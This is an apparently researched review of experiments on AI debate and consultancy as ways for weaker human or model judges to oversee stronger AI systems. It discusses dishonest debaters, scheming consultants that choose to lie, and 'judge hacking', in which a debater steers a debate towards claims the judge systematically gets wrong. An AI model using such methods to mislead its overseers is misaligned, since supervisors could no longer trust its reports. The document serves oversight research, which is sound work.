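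The most revealing test varied whether debaters could argue, quote the story, or do both. The model judge was less accurate when they could only argue. It was more accurate when they could only quote than when they could do both, because arguments mainly helped the side with the wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues' first experiment had a similar result, so the 2022 and 2024 findings may conflict less than they seem to. The 2022 judges could also consult the story itself, whereas in 2024 the judges' only source was the debaters, and the researchers compared debate with a lone adviser or with guessing.

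That makes the judge's access to the text the most likely explanation, but this difference also has the least direct evidence. No one repeated the later debates with the story open to the judge. The closest evidence comes from unsuccessful experiments that Khan and colleagues ran before they turned to hidden texts. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate was worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. With GPT-4 debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as judge, debate did not improve on Claude 2's own answers to MMLU exam questions. But these were different tasks, and on many of them a debater who had to defend a wrong answer gave up.

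### Finding evidence or judging reasoning

The main objection to the hidden-text results follows from this. In Khan and colleagues' central experiment with a model judge, the judge was the same model as the debaters and lacked only the story. Once a debater quotes the right passage, such a judge can understand it as well as the debaters can. On this view, the experiments tested whether competition reveals useful evidence, not whether a judge can supervise reasoning that it couldn't do itself.

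Much of the evidence fits the objection. Quotations without arguments worked best for the model judge, and bad choices of quotation caused most of the mistakes in model debates. In a survey of 16 human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 26% of the debates judged wrongly, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text.

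Still, student consultants revealed more of the story than student debaters did, and the consultants' judges were less accurate, so seeing more of the story can't be the only reason debate helped. Michael and colleagues suggested that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent can't refute it, even if nobody quotes further evidence. An opponent also decides which passages the judge sees, as with the planted invoice in the debate about Pashkov. An opponent can help in both ways without the judge having to follow an argument that is beyond them.

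Khan and colleagues accepted that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. They expected other fields to have their own checks, such as simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics, but noted that a strong model may know things it can't cite. Michael and colleagues raised a similar concern that a few short quotations may not convey expert intuition or patterns learned from a great many examples.

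When a reader called the hidden-text setting narrow, Valentine agreed. He said that models weaker than GPT-4 were too poor at judging to be useful, and that hiding a text lets researchers use the strongest available judge while leaving it something to learn. His team had spent only a few weeks on other tasks, so he did not treat the failures there as strong evidence. He would think less of debate if two GPT-5 debaters, with nothing hidden, could not help a GPT-4 judge do better than it would alone on a task where GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4. That experiment would address the objection by testing a gap in ability instead of a gap in information.

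The debaters' developers had also trained them to be honest. The models may argue badly for a wrong answer because they are reluctant to lie, which makes the truth look easier to defend than it is. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because debaters rarely conceded on it. They pointed out that if the dishonest side always conceded, judges would score 100% and the method would be useless for questions whose answers nobody knows. They left open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

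### Letting the consultant choose

Debate's advantage also depends on what the researchers compared it with. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that forcing a consultant to defend a random answer makes consultancy too weak a baseline. In his original form of open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, and developers reward it in training for how convincing a weaker judge finds its case. After training, they accept whatever answer it chooses. Even a scheming model should learn to choose the true answer if true answers are easier to argue for.

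Roger thought open consultancy might sometimes beat debate, because judges are erratic. In an invented example, the case for a true answer averages 51 out of 100 for convincingness and the case for a false one averages 49, but individual scores typically vary by 10 points. If the judge in a debate picks whichever case scores higher, the right answer wins only about 56% of the time. A trained consultant that can't predict the variation scores higher on average by arguing for the truth, so it always does. An open consultant can also work through a long calculation before choosing a side, whereas a debater assigned a side risks proving its opponent right. Roger estimated a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY.

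A researcher who worked on the consultancy experiments replied under *Open consultancy* that the even split was meant for measurement, not for practical use. The researcher argued that if judges could defer to a mostly accurate model, differences between oversight methods would be hard to detect. A model trained through debate could also choose its own answer, the reply continued, so open consultancy should be compared with a form of debate that allows this. Roger accepted that assigned answers help researchers learn how to make debate work. He maintained that anyone looking for the best way to use an untrusted expert still needs a comparison with open consultancy, the stronger baseline.

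Akbir Khan disputed the assumption that an argument is equally convincing in debate and in consultancy. He said he could write plausible cases that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept it, whereas a judge who sees both has to compare them. He added that where lies are more convincing than the truth, a scheming consultant who can choose a side will always lie, while one who is assigned a side has to defend the truth half the time. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better with very capable systems, but thought that only experiments could show when the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

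Neither hidden-text study included an open consultant, but GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy suggests how well one might have done. The model answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could read the story, so a judge who accepted its answers would have done better than either the people or the model that judged its debates. That would have worked only because the model was answering honestly, which a supervisor of an untrusted system can't assume.

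## Debates judged by people who lack expertise or hold a wrong belief

A judge who can see all the material but knows less about the subject than the debaters may have to choose between two explanations without being able to check either. A judge can also hold a wrong belief about a real subject before the debate begins, which is hardly possible with a story they have never read.

### Non-programmers judging code

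*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes an attempt at New York University to have people with no programming experience judge questions about code. Each question showed a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the output the function would produce. The functions came from HumanEval and APPS, two collections of programming problems, and GPT-4 wrote plausible wrong outputs. Judges could see the code and search the web.

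Five people who had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues took part in two pilots. In each pilot they worked through the same four questions, two as debates and two as consultancies.

| Questions | Model arguing | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (easier) | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| APPS (harder) | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

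These numbers are far too small to show which format is better. In the first pilot, for instance, both wrong verdicts after debates concerned the same function. It looks like it converts 8 to base 3, which would give 22, but it returns 222 because it subtracts 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3.

Judges did so well in consultancy that the researchers were troubled. They had included it partly to check that the experiment was valid, because if a lone dishonest expert can't fool the judge, an opponent has nothing to correct. GPT-4 Turbo argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. For example, one function counts the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", so the answer for "Hello world" is 0. A consultant defending the answer 1 ended up claiming that the text qualified through "a unique, conceptual logic embedded within the function". The judge noticed that it kept using words like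 "metaphorically" and never gave solid evidence. Another judge worked through a calculation by hand, so a non-programmer could answer at least some of the questions.

Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer halfway through. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest side then made mistakes too. Giving each model a record of the variables' values as the program ran, with a falsified version for the dishonest side, made little difference. One consultant defended its answer by saying that 14 is less than 5. In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 66% after honest consultancies and 87.5% after dishonest ones. The overall average of 70% implies that only two of the ten consultants defended a wrong answer, so this pilot barely tested deception.

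Judges made only one or two searches per session, and some searched only for a variable name. The lack of searching matters because a clever liar could invent false but mutually consistent rules of Python, and someone who doesn't know the language could expose them only by looking them up.

The project was dropped. In its postmortem, the team judged that the dishonest models were too weak for a fair test, so it did not treat the result as evidence against debate. That seems right, though the pilots are not evidence for debate either. The team recommended training models to mislead, because commercially available models had been trained not to.

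### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. They surveyed 650 people about it and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

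Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. Then either two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim for three rounds, or one copy acted as a consultant. Judges could ask questions in both formats, then answered again. The study ran 448 sessions of each format. The judges' first answers provide a measure of direct answering.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
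|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the improvement as largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics. These figures measure how much more accurate judges were at the end of debate than at the end of consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and neither was the 4.7-point gap among sceptics.

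Much of debate's advantage comes from how poorly judges did with a dishonest consultant. Only 49% of judges who began with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued against it. Over all sessions, judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant defended it and 37% of the time when the consultant did not. If judges had responded the same way to an open consultant, which chooses its own side, it would have matched debate's 70% accuracy by choosing the right side on about 70% of claims.

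Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so they would have done better after consultancies by always saying 50%. The same was true of the student consultancies of 2023.

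The study is a weaker test of mistaken judges than it appears, though, because the two groups disagreed about the pandemic but began with almost the same accuracy, 64% and 62% in the debate sessions. Someone can believe that masks work without knowing how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The debaters also had reference sources to cite, so the gap between them and the judge was still partly one of information.

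In a second study, GPT-4o judged the debates while playing a human participant, with that person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. It was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, it was right after 69.8%, about the same as people. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced models. But the judge was the same model as the debaters, so the study didn't test a weaker supervisor. The judge also didn't match people's verdicts especially well. After debates, judges with personas agreed with the human verdict 66% of the time and judges without them 68%. Two judges as accurate as the persona judges and the people would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

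### Ten little-known technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tied the judge's belief more closely to the question. They picked ten developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Participants first chose between a true general statement and a false one, for example that people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they haven't. They then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the second was that it funded exploratory research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

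Someone who thinks such aircraft have never existed should lean towards the second. In practice, people's first specific answer was consistent with their general belief 67% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. It had no hidden text or verified quotations, and judges agreed not to look anything up. The dishonest debater had to stay consistent with the false general statement, so in the debate about supersonic flight it told the judge, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Its opponent pointed out that Concorde had entered service in 1976. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

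| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| – true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| – false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| – true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| – false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests), but the changes of mind are more persuasive than the averages. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. Consultancy moved people in both directions about equally: 16 of the 39 who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who began with the right answer switched away from it. It also raised their average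 confidence from 57% to 73%, much as people in Recchia's study became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers after checking them.

### How large the human improvement was

The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group. Most of that difference came from people with a false general belief, who started at 20% in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group. Carro and colleagues ran the two conditions as separate experiments, which differed in format as well as in the number of advisers. Consultancy judges chatted with the consultant, while debate judges read a finished transcript.

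The 16-point gain is a doubtful estimate of what debate adds, because the group started below chance. If all 92 people had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, their expected accuracy would have risen from 41% to 50%, more than half of the reported gain. They clearly did not do that, since coin-tossing would have lost about 19 of the 38 initially correct answers and the group lost 4.

The final scores are less impressive. With 92 judges, a score of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 47% to 68%, a range that includes guessing. Debate scored nine points higher than consultancy, but in groups this small, a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in four.

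The same study contains a better estimate, which includes another 232 people who read a debate and gave an individual verdict before joining a group discussion. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the one among the original 92, but the final accuracy is now clearly above chance. Accuracy rose from 28% to 44% among those who held the false general belief, and from 65% to 70% among the others.

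These figures suggest that Irving and colleagues were right to worry about belief bias in 2018, and that debate reduces it somewhat. The gap between the two groups shrank from 37 points to 26, but people who started with the false belief were still wrong more often than right after reading a correct argument alongside a false one. A developer who trained debaters on these people's verdicts would reward the debater arguing for the false answer in most debates.

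The judges' movement towards the truth is still notable, because nobody could verify quotations, and Khan and colleagues had expected a dishonest debater to invent whatever it needed under that condition. Perhaps true accounts of Concorde are more coherent than false ones. The rule about general statements may also have helped by forcing the dishonest debater to deny quite a lot of history, whereas a model free to choose its own lie would probably have picked a smaller one.

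Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned about the wider topic. After reading a debate on one question, 89 people answered a different one about the same technology, for instance whether the aircraft in an accident in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, against 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The researchers conclude that the benefit seems to transfer, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question under debate. However, the 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the similar scores don't establish transfer. The rise from 50.6% may also not be due to the debate, because the before and after questions were different and no group answered the second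 question without reading a debate.

Verdicts were more reliable when judges were confident. Of the judges who gave a verdict after a debate, including those in the human discussion groups, 61% were right. Among those who were at least 85% sure, 75% were right, but only 28% of judges were that sure.

### Language models judging the same debates

The paper's title contrasts people with weaker models. That contrast is about improvement, and a comparison of accuracy looks quite different. When given no instruction about what to believe, most model judges could answer correctly before the debate began.

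| Judge | Right before | Right after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes (p = 0.044) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes (p < 0.01) |

Claude Sonnet 4 still finished about 20 points above the human judges after its apparent loss of accuracy. Consultancy lowered its accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and that drop was significant. Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, fell from well above chance to slightly below it. Two other small models also declined, but not significantly.

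Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it gives the judge information than when it has to change the judge's mind. People learned about Concorde from the debaters, while the models had presumably read about it in training. A judge that starts at 93% can improve only slightly, but could do much worse after hearing a skilled argument for the wrong answer.

To create model judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told them in advance which general view to hold. This had a very strong effect on their answers. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with the true belief and 13% with the false one. After the debate, those figures were 93% and 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, with accuracy rising from 4% to 20% with the false belief and from 50% to 60% overall. GPT-4o also improved significantly overall, from 54% to 61%. The summary that weaker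 AI models do not improve is therefore too sweeping.

It is also unclear what assigning a belief to a model measures. The model was instructed to answer authentically from a given perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sticks to the false view may be following the first half of that instruction. Unlike a person who has never heard of Concorde, a model instructed to answer as if it hadn't still has information about it.

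### Panels of judges

A panel might correct its members' errors. The best human result in the study came from combining three people's verdicts on the same debate, giving more weight to the more confident judges. This weighted vote was right in 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% after it. Simple majority voting rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

These were not panels that met. The researchers formed 72 groups afterwards from 216 of the people who had read a debate, so the votes are a second look at the same verdicts. Weighting by confidence changed the final outcome for a net two groups out of 72. The size of the benefit is also about what arithmetic predicts. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

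p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The formula gives 62.8% for p = 58.6%, the accuracy of all 324 judges after a debate. This is almost exactly the figure for majority voting. When judges are usually wrong, the formula predicts that majority voting lowers accuracy. At p = 44% it gives 41%, and groups in which most people held the false general belief were right 42% of the time.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. People who discussed it in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who discussed it with two language models, one arguing for each answer, were right 54.3% of the time before and 57.1% after, which was not a significant change.

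The researchers built panels of three or seven model judges, with a narrow majority holding either the true or the false belief. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven copies were not significantly better than three. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges tended to conform during discussion, with those in the minority changing their answers much more often than those in the majority. In panels of copies, a minority judge with the right answer was also more likely to give in than one with the wrong answer.

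Discussion worked better in mixed panels. When the seven judges were different models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, and judges in the minority held out more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The experiment changed the models and the personas together, so it can't show which change helped, and nobody tested voting in mixed panels.

Work on model judges outside debate explains why copies add so little. In *SLMJury* (2026), where models judged whether answers were correct, the best panel of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. If each of K judges has an error rate ε, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

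(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

A panel of seven judges has a seventh of one judge's variance if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but the same variance as one judge if their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for panels of identical small Qwen3 models on one test, and around 0.7 for a stronger family of models. At 0.95, a panel of seven has 96% of a single judge's variance. At 0.7 it has 74%, a modest reduction for seven times as many judgments. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

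### When a debater can look for the judge's mistakes

Errors that judges share are more dangerous once debaters have trained against a judge, because the debaters can learn where it goes wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata examined this problem in a 2026 theoretical paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues describe the paper, a judge's systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and a jury of sufficiently different people or models might reduce the risk. A jury whose members share a bias would not give this protection, however large it was.

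A liar can beat a judge who is usually right by steering the debate towards a claim the judge gets wrong. Suppose that a judge is right about 95% of claims, and that a debate narrows down to a single claim, as in the format Barnes and colleagues used. If the liar can steer towards any of 20 claims, and the judge's errors fall on them independently, there is a 64% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one. A liar who knows which claim the judge has wrong will win. A majority vote of five such judges reduces the chance to about 2% if they err independently of each other, but it stays at 64% if all five make the same mistakes.

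The results from the model panels fit that prediction. Majorities that shared a false belief kept their error, and using larger panels didn't remove it. But researchers assigned the statements that Carro's debaters argued for, and the debaters had learned nothing about their judges. The accuracy figures are therefore averages over ordinary claims, whereas Voudouris and colleagues think the worst claim a debater could reach matters most.

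Geoffrey Irving's group at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now sees the problem in much the same way. The group's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weakness of debate and looks for rule changes that would partly compensate for it. It models a debate as a large branching computation, with questions to people at the ends of the branches. Designers can decide when to ask a person, whether to include counterarguments and how to train the judges.

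Those choices depend on knowing which errors people share, and there is still little evidence about that. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* called for experiments on the human side of debate in 2019. Seven years later, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues still described the human judgments behind AI training as "strikingly under-examined" and listed biased judgment and limited expertise among the main obstacles to supervising AI.

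## Debates judged by weaker language models

Experiments with human judges are slow and small. Michael and colleagues needed several months to collect 250 student debates and consultancies, and the results were barely significant. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges, which let them make about five million model calls in a single study.

### What a model judge can stand in for

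Model judges cost less than human judges and let researchers run the next version of an experiment sooner. They also let researchers control the gap in ability between judge and debater, for example by giving the same transcript to four judges of different strengths. A model can judge the same question in more than one format without remembering the answer from an earlier round.

The results apply to people only if the judge model makes the kinds of mistakes that people make, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared models with people at rating debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another, but stronger models did not always agree with them more closely. Two small Qwen models outperformed GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o3 did poorly. Rating a speech is also easier to fake than deciding which side is right.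 Khan and colleagues had already observed that different things persuade models and people.

The gap between judge and debaters should also resemble the one between people and advanced AI. A small model that fails to follow a three-step deduction has a different weakness from a careful person who never studied chemistry. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that judging debates might be unfamiliar to models, since developers tune them to answer questions directly, and that this would make debate look worse than it is.

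### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the hidden-text results would hold for other kinds of gap between debaters and judge. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and paired each question with one right and one wrong answer.

| Type of task | Questions |
|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles; GPQA, graduate-level science, with an expert's explanation that only the debaters see |
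| Nothing hidden | MMLU exams; TruthfulQA, which targets common falsehoods; PrOntoQA, artificial logic problems; GPQA without the explanation; GSM8K, school mathematics with solutions written as code |
| Images, nothing hidden | MMMU, college-level questions |

The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round each debater wrote four speeches and used the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

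Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

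On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

On tasks where the text was normally hidden from the judge, every judge did best when the researchers let it read the text. Even the weakest model did better this way than when it judged a debate between two stronger models.

The right-hand column matters more because it concerns ability gaps. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The informative results are therefore those for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which show a small benefit or none. With four judges tested, a p-value as low as GPT-3.5's would occur by chance about one time in seven.

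The researchers then read 24 debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it still reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were logic problems, which give a list of made-up rules and ask whether a conclusion follows, such as whether Fae the cat is herbivorous. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In half of the other twelve, which came from TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited this. The logic failures are more worrying because debate depends in theory on a judge being able to check a narrow claim once somebody has pointed to it, and here the strongest judge could not reliably do so.

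Judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three, and choosing the best of four speeches did not noticeably raise their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues saw both results as mildly bad signs for training, since picking the most persuasive speech approximates training a debater to win, with less compute. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either had no significant effect or lowered accuracy. The researchers guessed that weak judges were relying on their own reasoning instead of better reasoning in the transcript.

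### The small effect of stronger debaters

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues repeated the test across their text tasks with a tournament between five debaters. These were the four models and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that selected its best speech. The debaters exchanged only opening speeches, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged.

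Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. On the hidden-text tasks, verdicts also became more accurate as debaters improved, though less consistently than on QuALITY alone. On tasks with no hidden text, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy barely changed. A judge who can read the whole question depends less on what the debaters say. Unlike in the study by Khan and colleagues, the truthful side's advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

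Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. The researchers speculated that models favour arguments from their own model family, which may partly explain the ratings.

### Letting the debater choose

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and its opponent has to argue for the other. They reused existing sessions for this comparison, selecting those in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had been assigned the same answer it gave when asked the question directly.

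Judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate when a text was hidden from them, and about equally accurate when nothing was hidden. But in open consultancy, they accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, though they also rejected some right ones.

Someone who only wants answers from today's models might reasonably prefer open consultancy. However, training a consultant this way would reward its mistakes almost as reliably as its correct answers, so it would do little to reduce those mistakes.

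### A measure of whether honesty pays

Their objection to open consultancy led Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues to conclude that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. They proposed measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = ln(p₁) − ln(p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p₂ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an agent has argued for it. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the score is 0.29, and an agent does better by being honest. A judge who believes everything has p₁ = p₂ = 1 and scores zero, however truthful the consultant is. The discerning judge described earlier, who accepts 90% of true cases and 60% of false ones, scores 0.41 if those rates are treated as probabilities. With an open consultant,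 that judge was slightly less accurate than the credulous one, so the two measures rank the judges in opposite orders.

When identical debaters speak simultaneously, p₂ equals 1 − p₁, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent is on. The new measure then gives the same information as the judge's probability for the right answer. The argument therefore doesn't change earlier debate scores, only what they should be compared with.

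Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions. The agents were Claude and DeepSeek models, some with a calculator. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no calculator. The scores below use squared probabilities instead of logarithms and can range from −2 to 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
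| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Consultancy scored strikingly low, but debate only slightly outperformed the unaided judge. For simultaneous debate, the gain corresponds to raising the average probability that the judge assigned to the right answer from 81% to about 85%. This fits the modest effects that Kenton and colleagues found when nothing was hidden.

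The researchers blamed consultancy's failure on the judge's questions, which gave the consultant chances to manipulate the judge. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the consultants' instructions also differed from those given to the agents that wrote a single argument. The measure depends on models lying well when told to, and an average can hide rare disastrous failures. The researchers suggested studying worst cases next.

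Their argument seems right for choosing a training method, but a person who has to act on a verdict still needs to know how often verdicts are correct.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed forced positions. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. If the critic agrees with a correct solution, both win. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which uses the same solution but has no critic.

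The problems came from competitive programming, where hidden tests determine whether a program works, and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule linking each pair and apply it exactly to a new grid. The judge could see everything. Working alone, the debaters solved 61% to 74% of the problems, while the judges solved 52% to 65% of the programming problems and 13% to 29% of the puzzles.

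Most of the proposed solutions were correct, which makes plain accuracy misleading. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything scores 74%. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For either verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

where h counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, f the times it gave it wrongly, and m the times it should have given it and didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge who approves everything gets 85% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 43%.

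| Debaters and judge | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge right, consultancy → debate | Critic right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 | 80.5% → 87.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 80.8% → 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 69.7% → 80.7% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 | 81.9% → 83.1% | 79.8% |
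| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | 76.4% → 77.6% | 76.4% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions, and the researchers consider this figure the safer estimate.

Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. With the Gemini pairing, for example, the judge wrongly approved a solution on 18.3% of puzzles after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. A critic's agreement also helped judges accept correct solutions. Opus 4.5 rejected many correct grids that it could not have produced itself when it saw only the proposed grid. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of correct grids by 33 points.

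### The critic must know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues proposed that debate helps when the critic has a "usable advantage". The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

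One programming problem illustrates how the judge could check a critic's objection. The program had to build a tree whose branch sizes add up to a given total, and it tested whether the total was at least n, the number of nodes. Without the critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. After reading this, the judge worked out the bound itself, tried a case with three nodes and a total of three, and saw that the program would accept it even though no such tree exists.

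The gpt-oss judge behaved differently on another problem. The critic pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table that listed zero as a special case handled by the program, though the code contained no such case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To measure how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge had done so in 91% to 100% of full debates. In the gpt-oss pairing, the rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and with the small Qwen judge it fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked these labels, but labelling noise would not easily explain a drop as large as the one for gpt-oss.

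Five pairings are too few to establish the condition, as the researchers acknowledge. There are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so an irrelevant property of the models would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successes above the two failures. The researchers considered several properties before settling on the gap between critic and judge, including the judge's raw ability and how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them. Both puzzle pairings succeeded, while two of the three programming pairings failed, so the type of problem could also explain part of the difference in results.

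The two parts of the condition also failed together, and no pairing combined a better critic with a judge that didn't check, so the experiment can't show that checking matters separately. The part about the gap is almost true by arithmetic. In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, and a judge that rises to the critic's level necessarily gains about as much as the critic was ahead.

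A follow-up test on the first pairing gives better evidence because it changed only the judge. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better after consultancies, where it could find more of the errors without help, but no better after debates. With the simpler instructions as well, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

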